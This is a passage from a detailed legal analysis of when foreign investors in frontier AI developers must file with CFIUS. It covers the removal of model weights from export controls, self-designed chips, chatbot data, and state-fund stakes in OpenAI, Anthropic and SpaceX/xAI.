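The law firms discussed the uncertainty as a problem for exporters. Pillsbury wrote that Commerce had left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, and Morrison Foerster noted that it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied. A risk-based decision would also have made sense for an investor deciding whether to file with CFIUS. A declaration is short, and the penalty for missing a mandatory one can be as large as the deal. For a large investment with a board seat, a cautious lawyer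 would have had good reason to recommend filing, even if they thought a penalty was unlikely.

If an investor failed to make a required filing before a closing in September 2025, the repeal 14 months later did not erase the breach. Deals that were pending on November 19, 2026, are easier to resolve. Suppose the parties signed on November 10 and will close in late January 2027. The weights were still on the list at signing, which determines their critical-technology status. But the filing would be due in late December, when an export no longer needs a license under 4E091, so the parties probably don't have to file.

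A startup raising money for its first very large training run had no weights above the threshold yet. It could still have been "developing" a critical technology, especially since, as BIS pointed out, developers of advanced models set a budget for training operations before they begin. The rule included no example of this case, although new developers often raise money at this stage.

### Four investors in a closed-model developer

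The four investors in the earlier chip example show what the entry would have changed. This time they invest in an American company that trains a frontier model and keeps the weights secret. The model is above the 10^26 threshold and better than any open model. The company makes no other critical technology and has no role in critical infrastructure.

The results in the first column apply if BIS was enforcing 4E091 as written. The other two columns show the results without that entry, which depend on whether the company holds sensitive personal data on Americans.

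| Investor | With 4E091 | Without 4E091, no sensitive data | Without 4E091, sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Japanese company, 3 percent, board observer | Mandatory filing | Outside CFIUS's authority | Optional filing |
| B: Emirati state fund, 2 percent, no special rights | Outside CFIUS's authority | Outside CFIUS's authority | Outside CFIUS's authority |
| C: Emirati state fund, 30 percent, board seat | Mandatory filing | Optional filing if the fund gets control; otherwise outside CFIUS's authority | Mandatory filing, under the foreign-government test |
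| D: Chinese-owned company, 1 percent, technical access | Mandatory filing | Outside CFIUS's authority | Outside CFIUS's authority |

Investor B gets no special rights, so the entry doesn't affect it. Investor C must file in the last column because it is a foreign state's fund buying at least 25 percent of a company that CFIUS treats as sensitive. That rule doesn't depend on export licenses.

Investor A would have to file despite the allied exception, AIA. Japan was on the exception's list, so the developer could have sent its weights to Investor A without a license as long as the storage was secure. But the Code of Federal Regulations counts only three exceptions for CFIUS purposes, and AIA is not one of them, so an export to Japan would still be treated as needing a license.

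None of the three exceptions would have excused Investor A from filing either. BIS barred the use of the strategic trade authorization exception for weights, the encryption exception is for encryption products, and the exception for operating instructions and bug fixes does not cover a complete set of weights.

Treasury probably did not intend this result, because it chose the three exceptions in 2020, more than four years before BIS created AIA. Only four of the 18 allied destinations on the BIS list are also excepted states under the CFIUS rules. Qualifying investors from those four would have been exempt from filing, but investors from the other 14 would not, even though their companies could have received the weights without a license.

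A worldwide license requirement also removes most of the reason for using a license test. Treasury adopted the test so that the investor's country would matter, as it did for the chip designer. Under 4E091, nearly every foreign investor that got a board seat or technical access would have had to file, whether it came from Germany or China. The result would have been close to the 2018 pilot program, which exempted no country but did not cover frontier AI.

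### The effect on CFIUS's authority over small stakes

Investor D, a Chinese-owned company, is the most worrying case in the table. It gets access to a frontier developer's technical secrets, and without 4E091 CFIUS cannot review the investment, even if the developer holds sensitive personal data.

Critical technology appears in the definition of a TID U.S. business and in the definitions of two of the three rights that make a small stake a covered investment. Taking model weights off the control list can therefore weaken CFIUS's authority in both places.

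The right that matters for Investor D is access to "material nonpublic technical information." Apart from information about infrastructure, the Code of Federal Regulations limits the term to information that is "necessary" for developing or making a critical technology. Because model weights are not on the list of critical technologies, a frontier developer's training methods fall outside the term unless a technology on the list depends on them.

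ECCN 4E091 placed no export control on training methods, but it would have made many of them material nonpublic technical information, because a developer needs them to produce controlled weights. The word "necessary" leaves some borderline cases unclear. A record of failed experiments, for example, could save a rival a lot of money, but the rival could in principle produce a similar model without it.

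The decision-making right has the same gap because it also refers to critical technologies. Unless weights are listed, an investor's contractual say in when a developer releases its next model, or who may copy the weights, does not count as decision-making about critical technology.

How much authority CFIUS loses depends on the company. If a developer has no critical technology, no listed infrastructure role and no sensitive personal data, CFIUS has no authority over any non-controlling stake in it, even one that comes with a board seat and full access to the laboratory. A young company that is still training its first model and has no customers could easily meet these conditions.

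A developer with a popular chatbot is probably in a different position because of the data it holds. The CFIUS definition of sensitive personal data, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists ten categories of identifiable data, including health, finances and location. A company generally falls under the definition if it has held such data on more than one million people in the previous 12 months. One category covers private messages, but only if a main purpose of the product is communication between users, so conversations with a chatbot probably don't fit. The health category is more likely to apply, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and the developer can often link the conversations to an account.

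The threshold of one million people does not apply to a company that tailors its products to U.S. agencies with national security duties, or actively markets to them. A developer that makes a special version of its model for the military could therefore qualify with data on far fewer people, if some of that data falls into one of the categories.

For a developer that qualifies through data, CFIUS keeps its authority over foreign investors who get a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director, and over those who help decide how the company uses the data. It loses authority only where the investor's sole special right is access to the developer's model secrets or a say in decisions about the models. That is a smaller gap, and an investor large enough to negotiate for technical access will often want a board seat too.

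CFIUS still has the same power over control transactions. The CustomsMobile copy shows that the definition of control includes the power to decide a company's policies on its nonpublic technical information and the power to appoint or dismiss employees with access to critical technology "or other sensitive technology". Neither power depends on an export-control listing, so even an investor with a small stake might have control if it could dictate who sees a developer's weights. Permission to look at the weights would not by itself give an investor control.

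The same gap affects American investment funds with foreign backers. Federal regulations (eCFR) let a foreign limited partner sit on a fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment, on several conditions. One is that the partner gets no access to material nonpublic technical information through the committee. If a frontier developer's training methods don't count as such information, a fund could share them with a foreign partner on the committee without breaking this condition.

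## What else could oblige a frontier developer to file?

The mandatory rules can still apply to some frontier developers, even though model weights were removed from the control list. A developer may make another controlled product, such as an AI chip, or belong to a company that makes one. OpenAI probably makes a critical technology already, because of a chip it announced in June 2026. The parties may also have to file when a foreign government's fund buys a quarter or more of a developer, regardless of what the developer makes.

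### Developers that design their own chips

Every frontier developer uses chips that BIS controls. That alone doesn't make it a critical-technology business, but designing its own chip can.

OpenAI announced its own chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. The chip is for inference, which means running finished models rather than training them. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took it from design to production in nine months, and OpenAI plans to install it in very large data centers over several generations. Celestica, which assembles computer systems, also took part, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*. *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as companies that had already invested in their own AI chips.

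*Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the companies had published few specifications, but it describes the chip as reticle-sized, about as large as standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* later reported that the chip had better efficiency and throughput than Nvidia's Blackwell, which BIS restricts. A data-center chip that competes with Blackwell very probably falls under the same export-control entry, ECCN 3A090, which would make it a critical technology.

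OpenAI would find it hard to argue to CFIUS that Broadcom was the real designer and that OpenAI had only ordered parts. OpenAI's announcement describes a chip "architected around OpenAI's vision for the future of LLM inference". Mitchell credits Broadcom with the manufacturing side, but designing or developing a critical technology is enough for the filing test.

A lab that gives a supplier detailed advice on its next chip, or spends months testing prototypes, might be "developing" or "testing" a critical technology. None of the examples in the regulation settles whether it is.

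The chip route matters less for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their shares trade on stock exchanges, and a foreigner who buys some through a broker gets no board seat or technical access. OpenAI has raised money by selling large blocks of shares to chosen investors, who can negotiate for board seats and technical access.

### Which countries' investors would have to file

Whether a developer with its own advanced chip must file depends on where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an export license. BIS changed the list of countries on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that removed the entry for model weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule restored older license requirements for countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise missile-technology concerns, and countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia,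 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw an unacceptable risk that buyers would divert chips.

The table assumes that the investor gets a board seat without control, and that no shareholder from another country owns 25 percent of it.

| Where the investor is based | License for advanced AI chips? | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau | Yes | Mandatory |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes | Mandatory |
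| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, under the November 2026 rule | Mandatory |
| Japan, South Korea, France, Germany | No | Optional |
| Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom | No | None, if the investor qualifies as excepted |

According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirement covers related software and technology as well as the chips. This fits the purpose of the filing rule, since a board member is more likely to see a chip's design than to obtain the chips themselves. But the chip alone would be enough to meet the filing test, because the developer designs it and exporting it to Singapore would require a license.

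BIS exempted chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports the sale. The exemption will rarely help an investor under CFIUS rules, because a company with an American parent is usually not a foreign investor.

The rule added five countries to the list in practice. It shortened the list on paper, because it also ended the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. BIS had never enforced that requirement.

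Singapore matters most of the five. In 2025 CFIUS assessed 13 declarations from Singaporean investors across all industries, the third most after Japan and France. It assessed none from the other four countries. Singapore is also a common base for funds that invest money from elsewhere in Asia. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands counts as Singaporean under the test if its general partner runs it from Singapore.

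The change could apply to deals already under way. Suppose a Singaporean fund agreed in October 2026 to buy 2 percent of such a developer, with a board seat, and the deal was due to close on January 15, 2027. The chip was a critical technology when they signed, and the new license requirement took effect before the filing deadline of December 16, so the parties would probably have to file. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day grace period in the rule, but it is for qualifying shipments already on their way, so it would not help the fund.

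The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI.) Treasury also chairs CFIUS, so the department in charge of the filing rules helped choose the countries they cover.

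### Investors that run data centers

The same BIS rule created a license requirement that depends on how a buyer will use the chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips.

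Before this, BIS had hardly regulated remote use. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that approach to a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the export regulations. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server that foreigners could use but not download. An investor who only uses a developer's model through an app therefore probably receives no export.

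It is unclear whether the data-center requirement can make a CFIUS filing mandatory. For example, a Japanese cloud company that rents thousands of chips to Chinese customers might want a board seat at a developer with its own chip. BIS doesn't require a license for Japan generally, but might require one for that company's data centers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the parties must treat the investor as the end user, but the regulations don't specify what use to assume. A careful lawyer would at least ask the investor who its customers are.

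### Encryption and hacking software

A chatbot app encrypts what it sends and stores. BIS controls strong encryption for national security reasons, so in principle a developer could make a critical technology just by releasing a phone app.

Encryption in a developer's products seldom leads to a filing. Ordinary consumer software is available to anyone, and users can't easily change its encryption, so it can move to an entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Software under that entry isn't a critical technology. Many of the encryption products that remain on the stricter entry qualify for part of the encryption exception, one of the three license exceptions that can remove the filing requirement. The U.S. Treasury Department first exempted certain encryption technology in its January 2020 rule, in response to public comments.

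The exception covers only encryption, so it doesn't help a developer that also designs an AI chip. A developer that invents its own encryption methods may have to meet stricter conditions to use the exception.

BIS has a separate entry, controlled for national security reasons, for software specially designed to create, control or deliver certain hacking tools. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for this, even if it is good at finding vulnerabilities. A dedicated attack system built by an AI developer might well fall under the entry, and CFIUS does not recognize the license exception that BIS created for this kind of software.

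### SpaceX, a developer inside a rocket company

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, so it now both trains frontier models and builds orbital rockets, which are on the U.S. Munitions List. Exporting listed rocket technology generally requires State Department approval whatever the destination, and exemptions in the department's rules don't count in the filing test.

A foreign investor who gets a board seat at SpaceX must therefore file in almost every case, unless it is an excepted investor. Investor A, the Japanese company with a 3 percent stake and a board observer at the chip designer, could choose whether to file for that investment. If it invested in SpaceX on the same terms, it would have to file, even if it were interested only in Grok and never saw any rocket designs.

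The merger changed the filing obligation even though the models stayed the same. As a separate company with no controlled products, xAI could have sold that stake without a mandatory filing. CFIUS's authority to review the sale would have depended on the personal data xAI held.

If SpaceX sold a stake only in its AI business, and that business were a separate subsidiary, the parties would have to consider what the subsidiary itself makes. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, a company can qualify as a TID U.S. business by holding personal data "directly or indirectly", but the part of the definition on critical technology lacks those words. The subsidiary would therefore probably not count as a rocket maker just because its parent is one, and an investor with rights only in the subsidiary might avoid the license test. The parties would have to file if the investor also got a seat on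 the parent's board or if the subsidiary worked on rocket software.

### Does work for the military change a developer's position?

Selling a model to the Pentagon does not by itself put the model on the Munitions List. The list covers items based on what they are, not who buys them, and the military buys plenty of office software that is not on it.

A developer's custom models can be controlled even if its public models are not. Software directly related to a listed weapon is subject to the State Department's rules, so a model trained to guide a missile could be a critical technology. The Munitions List also has a catch-all category for classified items that fit nowhere else, which might cover a version of a model trained on classified data. Either kind of model would put the developer in much the same position as SpaceX. Companies don't usually publish the details of such work, so outsiders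 can't tell how many developers this already affects.

Military customers also make it easier to qualify as a TID U.S. business through personal data, because the one-million-person threshold doesn't apply to a company that "targets or tailors" products to national security agencies. In the examples reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company targets the military if it gives a discount only to uniformed personnel and advertises how useful its product is to them, but not if it gives the discount to all public employees, soldiers included. By that standard, a developer that sells a special edition of its model to the Defense Department is surely targeting or tailoring its product.

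A developer that builds a military product needs only a little sensitive data to be a TID U.S. business, and its own personnel files may be enough. Records about a company's own employees normally don't count, but there is an exception for government contractors' employees who hold security clearances, and clearance status is one of the listed kinds of data. So a lab with a military product and a few cleared engineers could qualify even if it had no consumer chatbot.

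That gives CFIUS authority over more of the developer's small foreign investors, but it doesn't make their filings mandatory. A defense contract doesn't trigger a mandatory filing either. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a declaration to state whether the company has had any contract with a federal agency in the past three years, or any contract involving classified information in the past five, but this applies only to parties who are already filing.

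### When a foreign government buys in

The second mandatory rule applies when a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in an investor and that investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID U.S. business. eCFR's *Substantial interest* defines each of these stakes as a "substantial interest."

Both stakes can be indirect, and as in the license test, a parent's interest counts as 100 percent. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign government owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of the investor, so the government's interest is 75 percent. If the holding company owned 49 percent, it would not be a parent and the parties would multiply instead:

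0.75 × 0.49 = 36.75 percent.

The government would then be below the threshold, and the deal would not need a filing under this rule.

The parties add together the stakes that national and local governments of the same country hold in an investor, such as Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's, but not the stakes of different countries. If three countries each owned a third of a fund, none would have a substantial interest in it.

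Investment funds get much the same treatment as under the license test. If a general partner runs the fund, only the government's interest in the general partner counts, and a similar exemption covers funds whose general partner is not a foreign person. Interests held by the governments of the four excepted states don't count.

CFIUS can waive the filing if the investor has a history of cooperating with the committee and shows that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

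### Does a chatbot make a developer a sensitive-data company?

The foreign-government rule applies only to TID U.S. businesses. A developer with no critical technology could qualify through critical infrastructure, but the regulation's examples include pipelines, oil storage and internet exchange points. It is much more likely to qualify through personal data.

First, the data must be identifiable. CustomsMobile's *Identifiable data* reproduces the test, which is whether someone could use the data to trace an individual's identity. A conversation stored with a user's email address easily meets it. Data with the names removed is still identifiable if either party to the deal could restore them, and so is encrypted data if the company can decrypt it in a way that would reveal who the users are.

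The data must also be of a kind that the regulation lists. The table covers the kinds most relevant to a chatbot.

| Kind of data | What a developer might hold | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Questions about symptoms, medicines or depression | Probably |
| Financial distress | Questions about debts or missed rent | Probably |
| Location | Position data from a phone app | Yes, if it comes from GPS, cell towers or Wi-Fi |
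| Biometric enrollment | Face or voice templates for identity checks | Yes, but an ordinary voice recording probably isn't a template |
| Private messages | Conversations with the chatbot | Probably not, because the other party is a machine |
| Genetic test results | DNA reports that users upload | Yes, with no minimum number of people |

The health category is the strongest. It covers any data "relating to" a person's physical, mental or psychological condition, whether or not the company is in the health business. A developer could object that it never asked for this information, and that a remark about a headache is not a medical record. The closest example is a maker of medical devices that solicits health details from its customers, so it doesn't resolve the objection. But the definition covers data that a company "maintains" as well as data it collects, and a developer that stores conversations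 maintains any health data they contain.

The threshold of more than one million people is not very high for a popular product. A chatbot with 50 million account holders would reach it if just over 2 percent of them had mentioned their health or their debts. The company adds the categories together, so in one example it exceeds the threshold with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000. The total can apparently include foreigners, as long as some of the data concerns U.S. citizens.

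Deleting conversations quickly doesn't keep a developer from qualifying. The regulation describes a company that collects location data, keeps it briefly and has records on only 200,000 people when it files. The company still qualifies because it collected data on more than a million people during the previous 12 months.

A young developer can qualify before it has a million users. The regulation gives the example of a mapping startup that has told potential investors it expects more than a million subscribers within two years and has made plans to expand. The startup qualifies because it has this goal and location data is an integrated part of its product. An AI startup with a similar pitch might qualify if sensitive data were equally central to its product, as in a medical or therapy chatbot, but the argument is weaker for a general assistant.

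Genetic results are unusual in having no minimum number, so one American who uploads an identifiable DNA report could, on a literal reading, make the developer a TID U.S. business. CFIUS may not want to rely on that reading, but a developer with a large consumer chatbot would have trouble proving that nobody had ever uploaded such a report.

A consumer chatbot company is therefore probably a TID U.S. business. A lab that sells only to other businesses and stores none of their data can more plausibly argue that it isn't one.

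### What 25 percent of a frontier developer would cost

The 25 percent threshold excludes nearly all state investment in the largest developers because these companies are worth so much. The table shows how much a quarter of a company would cost at several valuations, and what stake a state fund would get for $2 billion. It assumes that every share has one vote and that the valuation includes the new investment.

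| Value of the developer | Cost of 25 percent | Share that $2 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $2 billion | 25 percent |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 10 percent |
| $100 billion | $25 billion | 2 percent |
| $500 billion | $125 billion | 0.4 percent |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | 0.2 percent |

At a valuation of $500 billion, a $10 billion investment buys 2 percent, and reaching the 25 percent threshold would take $125 billion. Few state funds could invest that much in one company, and fewer would want to. The rule is much more likely to apply to a new laboratory raising its first few billion dollars. But a new laboratory may have no users yet, and without sensitive data or a critical technology it would not be a TID U.S. business.

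Founders often hold shares with extra votes, so a fund could own 30 percent of the equity but have less than 25 percent of the votes. Two funds from the same country could also buy 15 percent each, and the definition of substantial interest has no clause that adds separate investors' stakes in the American company together. However, CFIUS has authority over deals structured to evade its rules.

### What Investor C would face

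Investor C, the Emirati state fund, is the exception because it takes a 30 percent stake and a board seat. If the developer runs a popular chatbot, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. Large investments often close in stages, and the U.S. Treasury Department explained in its 2019 proposal that the parties must then file at least 30 days before the first stage that gives the investor a covered interest or right.

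A declaration would satisfy the legal duty, but CFIUS could respond by asking for a full notice. If the fund's rights amounted to control, the notice would lead to an investigation after the 45-day review unless CFIUS determined that the deal would not impair national security. The fund might do better to file a notice from the start.

Investor C could avoid the government rule by taking 24 percent instead of 30. It would keep its board seat, and CFIUS could still review the deal, but filing would be optional if the developer made no critical technology. If the developer designed its own AI chip, even a 1 percent stake with a board seat would require a filing, because exporting the chip to the Emirates would need a license.

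## Do frontier developers and their foreign investors file voluntarily?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether developers and their foreign investors file voluntarily, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential. The limited evidence suggests that at least some foreign investors avoid having to decide whether to file by taking small stakes without special rights, which CFIUS has no authority to review.

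### The main foreign stakes

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has the largest known foreign stake in a frontier developer. By February 2026 it had committed $64.6 billion to OpenAI, for about 13 percent of the company.

Most of the other large foreign investors belong to governments. Anthropic's backers include state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). It had also invested in the $13 billion round the year before. In May 2026, GIC was one of several co-leaders of a further round, in which Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX were significant investors (GIC, 2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined all three rounds, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site.

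| Developer | Foreign investor | Investment | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | $64.6 billion committed by February 2026 | About 13 percent once fully paid |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Part of a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 | Not public |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Part of rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Not public |
| Anthropic | QIA (Qatar) | Part of the same three rounds | Not public |
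| Anthropic | Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Part of the May 2026 round | Not public |
| xAI | QIA, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | Part of a $6 billion round in December 2024 | Not public |
| xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion in early 2026 | Roughly 0.25 percent of SpaceX after the merger |

State funds seldom publish what they put into a round, but the size of the rounds sets a limit. Anthropic sold about 7.1 percent of itself for $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, then 7.9 percent for $30 billion at $380 billion, then 6.7 percent for $65 billion at $965 billion. Each new round dilutes the shares sold earlier. An investor that had bought all three rounds outright would have ended up with about

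6.1 + 7.4 + 6.7 = 20.2 percent.

So no state fund could have reached the 25 percent that triggers the foreign-government rule through these rounds alone.

The investors' rights matter more to CFIUS than the size of their stakes, and those rights are usually in private agreements. The companies' structures suggest that ordinary shares carry little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November stock-market listing, states that a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, so an investor would need about half of the remaining votes to hold 25 percent of the total. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

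Anthropic and OpenAI adopted these structures to protect their missions from shareholders, foreign or American. As a side effect, a foreign fund can own billions of dollars in shares without having what CFIUS would count as control.

Anthropic also has a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, with no vote except where the law requires one. If a holder sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into ordinary voting shares. Non-voting shares don't by themselves keep an investor outside CFIUS's authority. A side agreement could still give the holder the right to appoint a board observer, which would make the investment a covered one if the developer is a TID U.S. business.

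### What the offering documents add

A company that lists its shares must publish a prospectus describing its structure, main owners and risks. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), but the public can't read a draft until the company releases it.

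SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, warns that the company needs State or Commerce Department authorization to share controlled technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Because of those controls, most foreign investors with a board seat must file with CFIUS, but those who only own shares don't have to.

Some people in China may already own SpaceX shares in this way. The news organization ProPublica used court records from a Delaware dispute involving the investment firm Tomales Bay Capital to identify SpaceX investors located in China or Russia. All of them appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. ProPublica also quoted a response that some might only have mailing addresses there and live elsewhere. Senators Warren and Kim wrote to the Defense Department about Chinese investment in SpaceX, which they noted is often the military's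 only supplier of critical services.

CFIUS can't review these investors' stakes in SpaceX if they hold their shares through an American-run fund and get no rights over the company, even though SpaceX makes rockets that are on the Munitions List. The gap for passive investment therefore extends beyond AI. It exists because Congress chose not to subject passive investment to CFIUS review, and listing model weights as a critical technology would not close it.

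Listing on a stock exchange will reveal more about the size of some stakes. An investor must normally disclose a holding of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares, and large fund managers report many of their American shares every quarter. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that GIC would keep its stake, so the size of that stake may become public in early 2027. The quarterly reports don't cover side agreements, so they won't show whether GIC has a board observer.

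### Why filings stay secret

By law, CFIUS must keep what the parties tell it confidential, with only specific exceptions. CFIUS explains in its annual report that this includes the fact that they have filed. The parties can reveal a filing themselves, and the President must announce any decision to block a deal or order a sale. Otherwise, a filing appears only in the yearly totals.

The secrecy is reasonable, because a notice can contain trade secrets and the names of a fund's backers, and companies would be less frank if competitors could read it. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a state fund filed and got clearance or never filed. Neither GIC's announcements nor Zawya's report of QIA's investments shows which happened at Anthropic.

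### What the parties get from filing

The main benefit of filing voluntarily is safe harbor, which normally keeps CFIUS and the President from reopening a cleared deal. According to the law firm Steptoe, a voluntary filing is generally the only way to get this protection for a deal within CFIUS's authority.

If CFIUS hasn't cleared a deal, its power to call the deal in never expires, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Steptoe, another law firm, says CFIUS has been willing to review deals years after they closed.

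Protection from later review matters more for AI than for most industries because the technology changes so quickly. A deal that looked harmless when a developer had a mediocre chatbot may look risky three years later, when the same company has a model that can break into computer networks. If the parties filed at the start and told the truth, CFIUS generally can't reopen the deal just because the technology has become more dangerous. That protects the investor but limits the government's ability to respond to new risks.

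Even after granting safe harbor, CFIUS can reopen a case if it discovers a material misstatement or a material breach of the conditions it set. Clearance covers only the deal the parties described, so an investor who later negotiates a board seat may need to file again.

A short declaration doesn't always produce safe harbor either. In 2025, CFIUS ended 11 assessments by telling the parties that it couldn't reach a conclusion from the declaration, a response HSF Kramer calls the CFIUS "shrug". The parties may then close the deal, but CFIUS can still review it later.

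### What filing costs

CFIUS charges nothing for a declaration. The fee for a notice rises with the value of the deal, from zero for deals under $500,000 to $300,000 for deals worth $750 million or more. On a $1 billion investment, the fee is 0.03 percent of the deal, and legal fees may well be higher.

Time is a bigger problem. Cases that went to an investigation in 2025 took a median of 91 days, according to CFIUS. That excludes the days before CFIUS accepted the notice and the days when government shutdowns paused the process, which totaled more than 120 for some active cases. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between its February and May rounds in 2026, so an investor that waited for a full investigation to finish could have missed one round and paid two and a half times as much in the next.

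When a filing is voluntary, however, the parties can close first and file afterwards, accepting the risk that CFIUS will object. They can also split the deal, so that the investor buys passive shares immediately and receives its board seat only after clearance.

A declaration is faster than a notice, but Steptoe considers it less suitable for deals with complicated ownership, extensive foreign-government interests, critical technology, sensitive personal data or government contracts. A Gulf state fund that wants a board seat at a frontier developer could easily have most of these features. If the fund files a declaration and CFIUS then asks for a notice, the fund has lost a month. CFIUS asked for a notice after about 26 percent of declarations in 2025, up from 15 percent the year before. Chinese investors also seem to consider declarations less suitable, since they appear in 92 notices from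 2023 to 2025 but only nine declarations.

Filing also requires both parties to disclose information. In a notice, the investor has to give details of its ownership, including personal information about its directors and senior officers, and a state fund may be reluctant to hand these to a foreign government. The developer has to describe its products, its customers and its dealings with federal agencies.

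Finally, CFIUS may attach conditions that bind the developer as well as the investor, such as requiring the developer to get approval before the investor's staff visit. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. Steptoe calculates that conditions affected 23 percent of notices in 2022, 9 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. The risk for a frontier developer is probably higher than these averages, because they include deals for office buildings and power plants.

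### Giving up the rights instead

The parties can avoid all these costs if the investor takes neither control nor any of the special rights that would give CFIUS authority.

A fund that mainly wants a financial return gives up little by forgoing a board seat. The shares QIA bought in September 2025 were worth several times as much by May 2026, and a seat would not have made them rise faster. The developer also benefits because it can close the round on time without giving the fund a place on its board. Most state funds investing in frontier AI probably have similar incentives, although proving this would require seeing their private agreements.

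Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), a law firm alert, advises parties that decide against filing to record in a memorandum, at the time of the deal, why they thought CFIUS had no authority or the risk was low. They can produce the memorandum if CFIUS asks questions later.

The weakness of this approach for the government is that an investor may have influence that doesn't come from its shares. MGX, for example, is both an investor in OpenAI and a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. A fund that supplies money, electricity and buildings will have the company's attention even without an observer on the board.

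CFIUS can consider contracts when deciding whether an investor has control, but a commercial relationship without an investment is generally outside its authority. Its annual report also omits such relationships. When the committee's agencies studied foreign interest in critical technologies, they looked at mergers and acquisitions and did not try to assess access through licenses or other contracts.

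### Cerebras and G42

The best-documented CFIUS filing by a Gulf investor and an American AI company involved Cerebras, a California company that designs very large AI chips. Cerebras is not a frontier developer, but the investor and the worries were similar. The public knows about the filing because Cerebras wanted to list its shares and had to describe the risk in its September 2024 prospectus.

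The investor was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer and accounted for 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. American officials had worried for some time about G42's past ties to Chinese companies.

Cerebras and G42 gave CFIUS notice of the deal. They then changed its terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS no longer had authority, and asked to withdraw the notice. The stock offering stalled, and Cerebras did not announce that CFIUS had cleared G42's investment until March 31, 2025, six months after publishing the prospectus.

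This filing may not have been voluntary in the ordinary sense. Lawyers call the long form a "joint voluntary notice" even when the law requires a filing. Cerebras's chips very probably needed a license for export to the United Arab Emirates, so the original deal would have required a filing if it gave G42 control or any special rights.

In either case, Cerebras had a strong reason to want an answer, because investors in a public offering don't like the risk that the government might later unwind a large shareholder's stake. A developer preparing to list has the same reason to resolve doubtful cases beforehand. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026 and may have obtained clearances that nobody has reported. The G42 case also suggests that changing to non-voting shares works better at the start of a deal than halfway through a review.

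### Does the Known Investor program favor AI's state backers?

Treasury launched the Known Investor program as a pilot in 2025, and it was still a pilot in August 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor. It lets certain foreign investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to report, so CFIUS already knows who owns and runs them when they file. The program is the fast track for frequent filers that Treasury expects to introduce in 2027.

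The program is for investors from allied and partner countries. It carries out President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025, which offers these investors easier access to American technology companies if they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. That condition could be awkward for some Gulf funds because they also invest in China.

If Treasury does favor frequent filers, some state investors in AI stand to benefit more than others. The figures below cover all investors from each country because CFIUS doesn't name individual funds. They include notices that the parties withdrew and refiled.

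| Investor's home | Notices, 2023–2025 | Declarations, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 62 | 45 |
| United Arab Emirates | 61 | 15 |
| Singapore | 43 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 6 |
| Qatar | 5 | 2 |

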